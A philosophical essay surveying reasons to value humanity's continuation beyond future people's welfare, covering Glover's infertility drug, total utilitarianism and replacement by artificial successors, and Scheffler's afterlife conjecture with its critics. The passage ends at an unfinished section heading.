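# Reasons to value humanity's continuation other than the welfare of future people

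## The question and the welfare answer

Most people who think about human extinction consider it among the worst things that could happen, but moral philosophers don't agree on why. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the deaths would be part of the reason, but they can't be all of it. As Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly and prematurely. In that case other people will outlive them, and the question is what value that has.

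(A few writers think it is worth less than nothing. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes the antinatalist position, on which the outcome where humans go extinct is better than the one where they survive for a very long time. Most of the philosophers below start from the opposite conviction and look for something that would justify it.)

In the 1970s the British philosopher Jonathan Glover devised a case of extinction without early deaths, which *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2020, first published in 2017) discusses. A drug makes people infertile but so happy that they don't mind being childless. Suppose that everyone alive willingly takes it. They live long, contented lives, and humanity ends when the last of them dies of old age. What, if anything, was wrong with taking the drug?

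It is hard to find a victim in such a case. Gregory Kavka, an American political philosopher, ran into the same difficulty in a 1978 essay, which God and the Good Life's *Gregory Kavka “The Futurity Problem”* excerpts at length. In his version, everyone agrees to sterilization so that they can consume and pollute as much as they like without worrying about who comes next. If the plan succeeds, there are no future generations for it to be unfair to, though one wants to call it unfair to them. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, allows that one may doubt whether an outcome can be bad when it is bad for no one.

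That doubt depends on the assumption that a person who never exists has lost nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns both assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by not existing and so have no claim to be brought into existence. If possible people did have such a claim, Glover's drug would wrong a great many of them.

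### Some terms

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Chronic pain lowers it, for example, and a good friendship usually raises it. Philosophers in this field use "happy life" to mean only a life worth living, and "miserable life" to mean one not worth living. Using the words this way doesn't require deciding what makes a life worth living, as a note to the 2017 text of *On the survival of humanity* explains.

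A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, as a great painting plausibly is, rather than only for its usefulness, like a banknote. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed, as a promise to meet a friend for lunch is when you come across a car crash on the way. Nearly every reason discussed here is pro tanto. Frick, for example, argues only that there are moral reasons for humanity's survival, and takes no stand on how weighty they are.

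A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about more good. The standard example is the surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for the organs, and may not. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is whichever one leads to the best outcome, so a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon should go ahead, if it really is certain that no further harm would follow. (Most consequentialists add quickly that it never is.)

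Mogensen separates the question of which outcomes are better from the question of what people ought to do. He assumes that the goodness of outcomes bears on what we ought to do, but leaves open whether other things do too. Someone can therefore think that a future with more happiness is better and still think that some ways of bringing it about are wrong.

### The Argument from Additional Lives

The best-known explanation of what is wrong with Glover's drug is that it prevents an enormous number of good lives. Glover, Kavka and Parfit all gave early versions. Frick, who doesn't accept the explanation, reconstructs it in five premises under the name of the Argument from Additional Lives. In paraphrase it goes roughly like this:

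1. All else equal, an additional happy life makes the world better.
2. It doesn't matter when the life is lived. So, all else equal, the more happy lives are ever lived, the better.
3. The longer humanity survives, the more happy lives there will ever be.
4. So, all else equal, the world goes better the longer humanity survives.
5. We have moral reason to make the world go better.

It follows that, all else equal, we have moral reason to make sure humanity survives for as long as possible. The qualification "all else equal" is needed because a longer human future might be worse in other respects, for instance by greatly increasing animal suffering. Frick sets that possibility aside, as most defenders of the argument do.

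Nearly all the controversy is about the first premise. Kavka defends it by first asking why present people's lives are valuable. A non-religious answer would probably mention pleasures, or experiences and relationships such as loving someone, or the capacity to set and achieve goals. Future people's lives would almost certainly have these things too. So those lives would be valuable, and Kavka thinks this is a reason to create them.

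Pummer (2016) gives a blunter defence in *Adding Happy People*. He argues against Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher who said that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Pummer imagines a button that would create billions of happy people on several Eden-like planets, and their descendants would also live happily for the foreseeable future. Pressing it requires no sacrifice and wrongs nobody, and he believes it would be wrong not to press it.

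Pummer's first argument is that persons are at most containers for happiness, which is what really matters, so it makes no difference whether a given amount goes into an existing container or a new one. He finds this argument fascinating but his second more persuasive. The second is that adding happiness is good to some extent "wherever it's placed", just as adding suffering is bad. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad to create a life of unrelenting pain. Those who hold the procreation asymmetry (a life's misery is a reason not to create it, but its happiness is no reason to create it) have to explain why happiness should be different, and Pummer thinks none of their explanations works. He concludes that we have about as much reason to create trillions of happy lives across the galaxy as we would have to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

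The second premise gets its appeal from a comparison by Kavka, which Frick also discusses. A universe with two planets of happy people seems better than a universe with one, even if the people on the second planet never meet those on the first or do anything for them, because their lives add to the good there is. If a second happy population adds value when it is far away in space, it is hard to see why it would add none when it is far away in time. A thousand successive generations should then be worth as much as the same people living at once on a thousand planets.

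Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. If the future would otherwise be long and the lives in it reasonably good, the theory implies that the deaths of everyone now alive would be only a very small part of what makes extinction bad. Most of the loss would be the welfare of the very large number of people who would never exist.

Da Silva (2015), however, argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that on most plausible consequentialist frameworks extinction is not necessarily bad, because sufficiently large gains to the present generation can make up for the lost future. Glover's drug would benefit the present generation in this way. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, a good life is worth 50 units of welfare, and humanity would otherwise have had 100 billion more such lives. The drug then destroys 5 trillion units of welfare. To make up for this, it must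 give each person who takes it 625 extra units, the value of twelve and a half good lives, which is more than ordinary contentment could provide. But if humanity had been going to last only one more generation of 8 billion, 50 extra units each would be enough, and a sufficiently blissful drug could make up for the loss. Many people who think the drug would be wrong don't think its wrongness depends on such a calculation, which is some evidence that lost welfare isn't their only concern.

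### Whose lives they are

The third premise is the bigger problem for anyone who wants humanity in particular to continue. It is the only one of the five that gives humanity a role. On this argument, humanity's survival is good because human beings produce more human beings, most of whom have lives worth living. Any other reliable source of happy lives would do just as well.

The formula for total utilitarianism makes this easy to check. If there are n individuals in a world, and u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ are their lifetime levels of welfare, then the value of the world is

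u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

and one world is at least as good as another if its sum is at least as large. The formula has no term for the date of a life, which is what Kavka's planets led us to expect. It also has no term for who the individuals are, whether they descend from us, or what they are made of. So let successors (beings, artificial or biologically altered, who would take humanity's place) have 100 billion lives at 60 units each instead of humanity's 100 billion at 50. The total is 6 trillion units against 5 trillion. The replacement is better by a trillion.

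Adjusting the theory doesn't help much. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount from every life before adding up, so that lives barely worth living count against an outcome, but the subtraction applies to humans and non-humans alike. Some theorists have proposed "lexical" versions on which higher goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, take priority over any amount of simple pleasure. That may favour humans over chickens, but not over successors capable of the same higher goods, or of more of them. Mogensen reports that Charles Blackorby and his co-authors would vary the critical level by species, setting it lower for those whose members have less integrated lives. But this depends on how unified a life is over time, and an artificial mind with a past and a future would presumably be given the same critical level as a human.

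Giving priority to people who already exist does not help either. Pummer grants, for the sake of his second argument, that it matters whether some happiness goes to an existing person or to a merely possible one. This protects people alive today but not our great-great-grandchildren, who are now just as merely possible as the successors. The claims that Beard and Kaczmarek want to leave room for do not favor humans either. If unborn humans can complain of never existing, so can unborn successors, and there may be more unborn successors than unborn humans.

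The one real condition is that the successors must have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Many philosophers tie moral status (counting morally in one's own right) to sentience, the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. On this view, a civilization of machines that built magnificent cities but felt nothing would be no better, in terms of welfare, than an empty planet. The cases below assume that the successors flourish.

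Someone who values welfare should want both humans here and happy successors on another planet, if there is room for both. Pummer's button adds people and takes nothing away from anyone. But if the two compete for the same land, energy and matter, total welfare depends on which of them gets more welfare from those resources. Mogensen credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with the suggestion that digital minds could be easy to copy and might reach forms of experience closed to biological ones. Such minds could be extremely miserable as well as extremely happy, and Mogensen takes no stand on whether the idea is too speculative. If something like it is right, digital minds would get more welfare than humans from the same resources, and someone who cared only about total welfare would have no reason to regret humans losing out to them.

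The welfare aggregation view holds that the value of humanity's future is only the sum of how well the lives in it go. This is a stronger claim than the Argument from Additional Lives, which gives one reason for humanity to survive and leaves room for others. Because the welfare aggregation view excludes any other source of value, it implies that humanity could be replaced without loss.

### Four test cases

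The following cases are devices made up for comparing the theories, and neither the cases nor their names are standard in the literature.

- Violent replacement: someone kills everyone alive and makes happier successors.
- Last generation: births stop, without anyone's rights being violated, and nothing follows humanity.
- Peaceful replacement: births stop, again without anyone's rights being violated, and flourishing artificial successors follow.
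- Gradual change: each generation alters its children a little, until the descendants are no longer human.

Glover's drug is a case of last generation. If flourishing machines took over the planet afterwards, it would be a case of peaceful replacement.

Most people would find violent replacement appalling, and it is the easiest case to deal with theoretically. In the invented figures, killing 8 billion people deprives them of at most 50 units each, or 0.4 trillion altogether, while the successors bring a gain of a trillion. A consequentialist who held the welfare aggregation view would have to approve of this net gain of 0.6 trillion, if the figures could be trusted. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing can reject the replacement for the same reason that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five. They don't need a theory of humanity's special value, because it is enough that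 each of the 8 billion has a right not to be killed.

This holds only where moral constraints hold. Consequentialists don't accept constraints as basic principles. Many people who do accept them think they give way when the stakes are high enough (perhaps one may kill one innocent person to save a million), and the stakes are about as high as they can get when all future welfare is at risk. For those people, the matter is less settled than it looks. Still, a familiar and widely shared moral rule does stand in the way.

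The same rule does not apply to the other three cases, because nobody kills anyone in them. Other constraints would forbid forced sterilization, but the stipulation about rights already excludes it. The remaining people all act within their rights when they decide to have no children or to have altered ones. Constraints of this sort protect people who exist, or who will exist, from being treated in certain ways, and a generation that never comes into being is not treated in any way. Kavka makes the same point about fairness.

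The welfare aggregation view implies a vast loss in the last generation case, subject to Da Silva's offsetting. Its holders cannot object to peaceful replacement, and they should welcome it if the successors are happier than our descendants would have been. They should judge gradual change by whether welfare goes up or down along the way. Many people feel that peaceful replacement would still be a loss, and are unsure about gradual change. Gradual change may not even count as an ending. Mogensen imagines a distant future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, copied originally from scans of human brains and with psychologies much like ours, and observes that this would strike many of us as very different from extinction as we usually picture it. If these reactions are justified, something other than the sum of welfare must justify them.

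### Other answers

Human achievement is one candidate. Kavka's second reason for wanting the species to survive was that its artistic, intellectual and scientific accomplishments would very likely continue. He compared a humanity that consumes everything and dies out to a person who chooses a short, intense life over a long one of growing accomplishment. This reason fits a more general view called perfectionism, which holds that excellence is good in itself, whatever it does for anyone's happiness.

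Mogensen's paper is the fullest recent survey of the reasons for and against wanting humanity to survive. He thinks perfectionism influences how people think about the future more than they usually admit, but that it is a shaky reason for wanting humanity to continue. More happiness always seems better, but more achievement may not be if it falls below what came before. He suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if Coppola had retired to make wine after *Apocalypse Now*. If the average level of excellence is what counts, a species could do better to stop near its peak. It is also unclear why the excellence should be human, since successors who wrote better symphonies and proved deeper theorems would raise the level. Thomas Hurka's narrower perfectionism ties excellence to the properties essential to humans. This sounds more promising, but Mogensen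 finds it unclear how to apply it over periods in which human nature may change.

The remaining answers depend less on what future beings would produce or enjoy. Mogensen's survey names the main authors, and the last answer on this list is an addition to it:

- Samuel Scheffler thinks that much of what people value in their own lives now depends on there being people after them.
- G. A. Cohen thinks that there is reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when something more valuable could replace it, and some philosophers count humanity among such things.
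- Johann Frick thinks that humanity has final value, and that caring whether it continues is part of responding properly to that value.
- People now alive may owe it to earlier generations, who made what they have inherited, not to let it all come to an end.

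## Scheffler's claim that our values depend on people living after us

Samuel Scheffler's answer starts with people who are alive now rather than future people. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that a giant asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He then asks how knowing this would affect the rest of their lives. He posed the question in two lectures at Berkeley, which he reprinted in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) with a third lecture and comments by four other philosophers. By "afterlife" he means the collective afterlife, the continued life of other people after one's own death, and he thinks it matters to people much more than they notice.

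Scheffler predicts that most people in the doomsday scenario would feel dismay, even though they wouldn't live to see the asteroid hit, and that many would lose interest in what they had been doing. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be a long way off, and most of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over many years, so a researcher would have little reason to carry on. Much the same is true of political reform and of making buildings safer in earthquakes. Fewer people would want children, and novelists and historians would be writing for readers who would soon be gone.

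People unsurprisingly give up on goals they can't reach. But Scheffler finds it striking that researchers cheerfully do this work now, knowing that they will probably die before the cure arrives. The work has a point despite their own deaths, but only if other people live on.

The doomsday scenario has an obvious flaw as a test of how much people care about humanity. The asteroid kills everyone you love who has outlived you, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. So Scheffler borrows a second scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, which is set in 2021, more than twenty-five years after the last recorded birth. Everyone lives out a normal life, but no one is born to replace them. This is close to Glover's case, except that nobody chose the infertility and it makes nobody happy. If the prospect still horrifies people, they can't be reacting to the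 early deaths of their children and friends, and there is no other identifiable person to grieve for. Scheffler admits that some of their distress would still be about particular things, such as nations, religions and crafts, which would die out too.

James's characters lose interest in nearly everything, including sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive their desire. Scheffler assumes only that people in the infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, stop seeing reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture. He stipulates that it is true, and most of the rest of his argument is about what would follow.

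### Three claims

One could easily hear the afterlife conjecture as the claim that extinction is bad, but it is a prediction about psychology. There are three claims here that need separate arguments:

- People would lose heart if they knew that nobody would live after them.
- They would be right to lose heart, because many of their activities really would be worth less.
- Humanity's continuation is therefore valuable.

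A student who fails an exam may lose all interest in chemistry, though chemistry is as interesting as before. Similarly, people who expected humanity to end might lose interest in their projects without good reason. Even if the value of those projects did depend on future people, it wouldn't automatically follow that humanity is valuable in itself. A comedian's act is worth little without an audience, but that doesn't show that the existence of those particular people is good in itself.

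Scheffler does not assume that because people would lose heart, they would be right to. The conjecture directly supports only the claim that people's attitudes depend on their confidence in a human future. He argues that people also tacitly believe that the value of their activities depends on there really being a future. Suppose that an all-powerful being offers to cure the despair of the infertile world, either by restoring humanity's future or by handing out a drug that makes everyone falsely believe in one. Hardly anyone would think these options equally good, even though both would cure the despair.

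This is still an argument about what people believe, and Scheffler allows that they might be mistaken. He doesn't think it very plausible that they are mistaken about cancer research, but he is less sure about scholarship. If a historian in the infertile world dropped his planned research on Bulgarian military history, he might be making an error, or he might have discovered that the work's value had always depended on its place in a continuing human history.

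### Whether people would lose heart

The main support for the conjecture, as Scheffler openly acknowledges, is that he finds it plausible and hopes his readers will too. By "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, excluding people who expect to survive death in the religious sense. James's novel is further evidence only of what one good novelist found believable. Even in the novel, the collapse has another cause. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that the characters hoard goods because no younger people will look after them in old age. And in Alfonso Cuarón's film of the book, the factional fighting continues after a baby is born.

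Scheffler foresaw the worry about old age. He asks readers to imagine that thoughtfully programmed robots will care for the last people alive, and finds it incredible that this would restore their calm. He also rejects the suggestion that the trouble is only disappointed expectations, because he thinks people who grew up knowing that they were the last generation would never acquire the confidence that others had lost. Both answers are reasonable, but they are only guesses about how people would react.

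Hiller thinks philosophers should work with social scientists on this question. Economists and psychologists who study discounting (how much less people value a benefit because it comes later) largely agree that people heavily discount the good of future generations. The record on climate change suggests the same. But psychologists since Erik Erikson in 1950 have also studied "generativity", a concern for later generations that tends to deepen with age, partly because people want to leave a legacy.

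Neither line of research tests the afterlife conjecture. Both are about how much people care for future generations, whereas the conjecture is about what would happen to people's other interests if there weren't going to be any future generations. People could care little about future generations and still lose interest in other things without them, just as most people give no thought to the water main under their street until it bursts.

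Surveys that ask how bad extinction would be wouldn't settle the matter either, because someone can rate extinction as the worst thing that could happen and still carry on gardening. A survey would have to ask people about their own work, friendships and pleasures in the infertile world. Even then, the answers would be hard to trust. The philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book for Boston Review in 2014, expects his predictions of how he would react in such cases to differ systematically from how he would in fact react, because people like to see themselves in a good light. The conjecture seems fairly likely to hold for cancer research, but much less likely to hold for gardening.

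### Whether they would be right to

Scheffler thinks some things would keep their importance in the infertile world. People would still have reason to want severe pain to stop. Friendship would probably keep much of its importance, though the outside interests that friends usually share might fade. Games are also an exception. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly square matters to a player only within the game, so it has no further point that news of humanity's end could take away.

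His critics think the list of exceptions should be much longer. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice of *Death and the Afterlife*, Susan Wolf, one of the four commentators, holds that the news would be unsettling at first but that people could and should "snap out of it". They could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. Harry Frankfurt, another commentator, thinks making art is fulfilling in itself. Altshuler, who is sympathetic to Scheffler, says in *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020) that the disagreement is often mainly about how many projects would keep their value, and how much of it they would keep.

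Timmerman makes the best case for the critics in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for an exhibition that lasts one night. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much. If Scheffler is right, Alice may now think her work less valuable, because the tradition of sculpture will die out. Timmerman thinks this reaction would be misguided, although he concedes that reasonable people disagree.

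Ice sculptures are unusual because Alice never had a future audience to lose. Altshuler gives the example of home brewing, which someone might take up for the pleasure of experimenting. People who stick with it for years tend to join groups, teach beginners and start to care whether anyone will be brewing after them. Even though their beer would taste the same in the infertile world, they would lose part of what they value.

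Timmerman's main argument doesn't depend on Alice. Suppose that a young cancer researcher expects the total value of her life, in well-being and meaning, to be *n*. She then learns of the infertility, and her research turns out to be worth less than she thought. If she can take up other projects that bring the total back to *n* or more, extinction needn't be bad for her, all things considered. Timmerman offers four reasons to think that most people could do this:

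- Most people's jobs mainly serve people who already exist.
- The crisis would create new work worth doing, such as counselling the despairing and finding homes for children who need adopting.
- People could stop making sacrifices for the future. They could drive inefficient cars and build thirsty golf courses with a clear conscience.
- A great deal of valuable work would remain, above all the relief of extreme poverty, through which one person with a moderate income can save hundreds of lives.

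The fourth reason matters most to him. He thinks such work can do more good than cancer research, where someone equally able would probably take the place of a researcher who left. He limits the argument to cases in which society keeps functioning and most people have many years left. He grants that worthwhile projects would become scarce as the population shrank.

Scheffler replies that saving a child's life is worth so much because the child can go on to have a good life, and he isn't confident that people would count anything as a good life in a world without a future. If little would be worth doing there, relieving poverty would be worth less too. Timmerman's argument therefore needs most ordinary goods to keep their value once people learn that humanity will end, and this is what Scheffler and the critics disagree about. The critics seem to be right about ordinary goods, since it is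 hard to believe that a meal with friends, or a year of good health for a six-year-old, would be worth much less because of what happens a century later. Scheffler's claim would then be limited to research, reform, traditions and other things people do partly for their successors, which are still a large part of many lives.

Timmerman still thinks people could reasonably lament the infertility. He describes a family who study art history for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had, but it makes sense for them to mind about the Louvre. In the same way, someone who had built a life around becoming a parent could lament the infertility even if she ended up no worse off. Everyone could also lament that the world will contain far less good than they expected.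 Here Timmerman compares humanity's end with the loss of a distant planet where intelligent beings were about to evolve and would have lived lives as good as ours. He thinks the impartial part of our regret should be comparable in the two cases. Presumably it would disappear if equally happy creatures took humanity's place.

### Value that always depends on a later generation

Scheffler writes that the idea that things matter can keep a secure place in our thinking only if humanity has a future. In Boston Review, Johnston raises the different worry that just any future might not be enough. If humans were going to survive only as docile food for aliens, he argues, that would be about as demoralising as extinction. He concludes that the claim should be that people's lives can be full of value only if later people's lives are too.

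But humanity will end one day. The last generation will have no successors, so on this claim their lives won't have the right kind of value. The generation before them will then have only successors whose lives lack this value, so their own lives will lack it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, which implies that nobody has ever had a life worth valuing. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money and eventually runs out of new investors.

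Some earlier thinkers came closer to this than Scheffler does. On Altshuler's reading, Simone de Beauvoir held that a project remains meaningful only if other people can take it up. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics, wrote in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy the meaning of life because people's works would no longer outlive them.

The regress works only if the value of each generation's life depends entirely on the next generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generation's life has 50 units of value regardless of what happens later, plus half the value of the next generation's life. The last generation then has 50 units, the one before it has 75, the one before that has 87.5, and earlier generations get closer and closer to 100. If the 50 were zero, every generation would have zero, as in the Ponzi scheme. Scheffler says that many things would matter less,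 and he lists some that would matter anyway, so he can accept partial dependence and avoid the regress. His remark about the very idea of things mattering is harder to defend.

Johnston's answer is that some of life's value doesn't depend on later generations, such as the joy of eating, talking, playing games, making love and listening to music. He thinks that even the last people might be sustained by gratitude for what human life has been.

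The same numbers help with Scheffler's puzzle about Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. The puzzle is why this is silly when it wouldn't be silly for someone in the infertile world to give up on research. Scheffler takes it as given that people don't need humanity to be immortal, only to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after they die. He isn't sure they have a reason for this, and suspects they just don't know how to think about billions of years. In the toy model they would have a reason, because a generation living ten generations before the end falls short of 100 by only about a twentieth of a unit.

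Scheffler's argument gives people now alive a strong reason to want the next few generations to exist, but hardly any reason to care whether humanity lasts for ten thousand years or ten million. Later generations will have the same reason to care about their own successors, so people in the thirtieth century will have a strong reason to want humanity to survive into the thirty-first. But anyone who thinks that we, today, should already see humanity's end in the distant future as a terrible loss needs a different argument.

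### What this would show about humanity's continuation

Something people need for their other pursuits may be valuable only as a means. Without oxygen, for example, nothing would matter to anyone, but nobody concludes that oxygen matters more than their friends. Scheffler replies that humanity's continuation, unlike oxygen, also matters to people in its own right. He adds that people would see humanity's ending as a reason why other things mattered less, whereas a lack of oxygen would stop things mattering to them only by killing them.

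Scheffler goes further and argues that, in certain respects, the coming into existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and we don't treat this as a crisis. We would in the infertile world, where the only difference is that no new people will be born.

Hiller argues that this is a fallacy. In the infertile world the present generation dies and nobody follows, and the two together seem catastrophic. His example is a trek through the desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples is a nuisance, but then losing the oranges too is fatal. It doesn't follow that oranges are more valuable than apples, because the traveller could have lost them in the other order.

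To apply this to humanity, he gives invented values to three of the four possible situations:

| | Future generations come | No future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Present people live on indefinitely | 11,000 | ? |
| Present people die as usual | 10,000 | 100 |

Scheffler in effect compares the loss of 1,000 down the left-hand column, from losing the present generation's long survival, with the loss of 9,900 along the bottom row, from losing future generations. But this comparison doesn't settle the value of the empty cell, where the present generation lives on and no one comes after it. If that value is 10,500, then starting from the top left, losing future generations would mean a loss of 500, and losing the present generation's long survival would mean a loss of 1,000, so the present generation's survival would matter more. Hiller suspects that many people, if they could choose, would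 rather live on themselves than have others live after them.

Hiller is right about the comparison if "matters more" means that people would choose strangers' existence over their own survival. Scheffler could retreat to the narrower claim that the prospect of extinction undermines our other interests more than the prospect of our own death does, and some of his wording suggests that this is all he meant. The table isn't evidence against that claim, or against the view that humanity's end would be a catastrophe given that we are all going to die anyway. Hiller grants that last view for the sake of argument.

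Johnston offers another explanation of why nobody panics about the eventual death of everyone now alive. People love one another as mortals and have already partly accepted deaths that come at the usual time, but they have no familiar lifespan in mind for the species. He also tries to design a fairer test. Suppose your tribe makes up half of humanity and is infertile. Would you save its present members if doing so meant that humanity ended some generations earlier than it otherwise would? Johnston doesn't know what he would choose, and he doubts that such strange cases can measure anyone's deepest values.

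Several of the commentators also objected to Scheffler's remark that the scenarios reveal the limits of our egoism. If I need future generations in order to keep my own interests alive, then my reason for wanting them is partly about me. Wolf and Frankfurt both said so, and Niko Kolodny, the book's editor, made a similar point. Scheffler replied that not much turns on the word "egoism". This is fair as far as his psychology goes, but the objection does bear on the step to humanity's value. Reasons about me explain why I would be sorry if humanity ended. They don't explain why humanity would be worth keeping if I could be distracted from the loss. Frankfurt adds that the wish for the species to continue may be little more than something natural selection has left in us. That wouldn't make the wish any less real, but a wish with that origin is weak evidence that its object is valuable. (In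 a 2018 book Scheffler offers reasons for caring about future generations that go beyond these predictions.)

### What the reactions reveal about our values

Scheffler uses the scenarios to identify three features of how people value things. First, people would mind a catastrophe that they wouldn't live to see, so they care about more than their own experiences. Second, they wouldn't calculate whether the end of all love and joy outweighs the end of all torture and misery before deciding how to feel. He takes this to suggest that they care about more than whether the best consequences come about. Third, to value something is normally to want it to last and to see reasons for preserving it. He calls this the conservative dimension of valuing. Traditions are his main example, because they preserve what people value beyond any one person's lifetime.

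Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, agrees that people have reason to hope that humanity outlives them, but asks whether this reason depends on the attitudes Scheffler links to it. He describes people who think only experiences are valuable, judge everything by its consequences, and see traditions merely as ways of producing good things. They don't care whether anyone in the future remembers them or shares their values. These people could still want humanity to last, because a longer human history may well contain more of what is valuable. Cholbi thinks their reason is at least as strong as the one Scheffler describes.

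He first considers whether the dismay is sympathy for the last generation, who would see their projects fail and would have to live knowing that humanity was ending. Sympathy explains some of the dismay, but not what people feel about Glover's drug, because the last generation in that case is perfectly content. The people in Cholbi's case would have to explain their dismay by appealing to all the good experiences that never take place.

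He says that consequences become central once we can do something about extinction. If the only way to keep humanity going were to create people whose lives would be barely worth living, no reasonable person would ignore that. This is true, but Scheffler denied only that consequences are all that matters.

Cholbi's point about preservation is better. Anyone who wants to preserve a thing presumably values it, but people can value a thing without wanting to preserve it, as when someone values childhood but doesn't want to remain a child. Scheffler wrote that the connection between valuing and preserving is almost conceptual, but this example suggests it is looser. Cholbi notes that Scheffler speaks only of what the reactions "suggest" or "highlight", and seems to retreat a little further in his reply to Seana Shiffrin, the remaining commentator.

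The hope that humanity will continue is poor evidence for Scheffler's three features, because people with very different values could share it. But the people Cholbi describes have a reason for this hope that is essentially the Argument from Additional Lives, and it would give them no objection to peaceful replacement if the successors had experiences as good as ours. Peaceful replacement is therefore a better test than the asteroid for telling the two outlooks apart. Someone who would still be dismayed, knowing that the successors would flourish, must care about something other than the quantity of good experience. Scheffler expects that most people would be dismayed, since he doubts that a new species of persons would seem to us just as good as the survival of our own.

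## Scheffler's reasons of love, interest, valuation and reciprocity

The doomsday and infertility scenarios concern how people would react to humanity's end, but these reactions don't by themselves establish reasons to value its continuation. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) tries to supply such reasons. He argues that our existing values and attachments give us strong reasons to want the chain of human generations to continue, apart from any duty of beneficence (the duty to do good for others) that we have toward future people.

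Most philosophers who write about future generations start from beneficence. *Attachment and Axiology*, the book's fourth chapter, describes them as looking for a population axiology, a principle for ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of people, and then deriving our responsibilities from the ranking. Total utilitarianism is the simplest such principle. Scheffler points out that philosophers don't agree on an axiology, and he thinks our concern about our successors needn't wait until they do. He also asks why, even if they agreed, anyone would or should care which outcome their principle ranked higher.

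Scheffler also thinks that beneficence gets the object of our concern wrong. It directs us to the welfare of future people in general, but we want something more specific: for the generations to carry on, each producing the next as it always has, in conditions that allow them to flourish. *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (Crocker, 2021) quotes a passage from the book in which Scheffler says that we think of future people as our successors, in an order of time and causation, rather than as an unstructured group. He still gives beneficence some role, but he doesn't think our strongest reasons come from it.

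### From valuing to reasons

Scheffler argues from reactions to reasons using an account of what it is to value something. He thinks this takes more than believing that the thing is valuable. *Motivating future-oriented actions* (Westerink, 2020) lists his further conditions: you must be susceptible to various emotions about the thing, feel that those emotions are appropriate, and be disposed to treat facts about the thing as reasons for acting. For example, you can believe that your neighbour's friendships are valuable without valuing them yourself. But when your own friend falls ill, you are upset, you think it right to be upset, and you see a reason to visit the hospital.

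You do have that reason if the friendship is worth having. Scheffler thinks the same holds for humanity. The dismay people would feel in the infertile world is a sign that they value humanity and many things that depend on it. If they are right to value these things, they have what he calls attachment-based reasons to preserve them. The argument therefore works only if these things are worth valuing.

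Scheffler argues that attachment can give us reasons to care about people who don't exist yet, even though it favours what already exists. He says we are attached to existing things, such as humanity, music and science, that can last only if there are later people. Westerink illustrates the bias towards existing things with an example from the book, in which a painter can't value a picture she will paint one day in the way she values the one she is working on, because there is nothing yet for her to be attached to. Cohen's case for keeping existing valuable things begins from a similar bias.

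### Love

Reasons of love come from attachment to humanity itself. People are distressed at the thought of someone they love coming to harm, and Scheffler thinks many feel the same way about humanity but seldom notice because they take its survival for granted. He quotes with approval the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who confessed to a "strong, personal, unprincipled preference" for human life to continue and thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped.

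It isn't obvious that people love humanity as a whole. Westerink discusses Avner De-Shalit, a political theorist who thinks that what we want to survive is our own community, because it carries on the ideas and customs we identify with. Scheffler's infertility scenario can't be used to test this, since every community dies out along with humanity. Westerink instead imagines two communities, sometimes rivals, that share the earth. A meteorite is about to destroy the first one's land, and the second may survive if the first warns it to flee. Westerink expects most people to agree that the doomed community has a reason to prefer a world in which the other lives on.

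Most people would probably agree, but they might be thinking only of the neighbours' lives. In a cleaner version, everyone now in the second community would be safe either way, and the question would be whether it matters to people in the first that the second goes on having children. That seems likely to matter to many people, though perhaps less than their own community's survival.

Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Metz (2016) argues in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race* that our attachment to humanity explains our concern for its fate better than our wish to contribute to its future does. *On the Love for Humanity and Future Generations* (2025) uses our reactions to a range of possible futures to defend a qualified version of the claim that we love humanity.

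Love probably gives us reason to care about a more distant future than the other three reasons do. Humanity exists now, so its end would be the loss of something we love whether it came in three hundred years or thirty thousand. Similarly, parents who hope that a child will live to ninety are usually hoping for something well after their own deaths. De-Shalit, however, thinks that concern for a community weakens as later members come to have less in common with us, and Westerink extends the point to all of Scheffler's reasons. They are surely right that we feel less concern, but it is less clear that the reason weakens too, since people also feel little about distant famines that they have good reason to relieve. If our remote descendants had nothing in common with us, they might no longer be what we love, but that would be because of how much they had changed, and that much change could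 happen within a century.

### Interest

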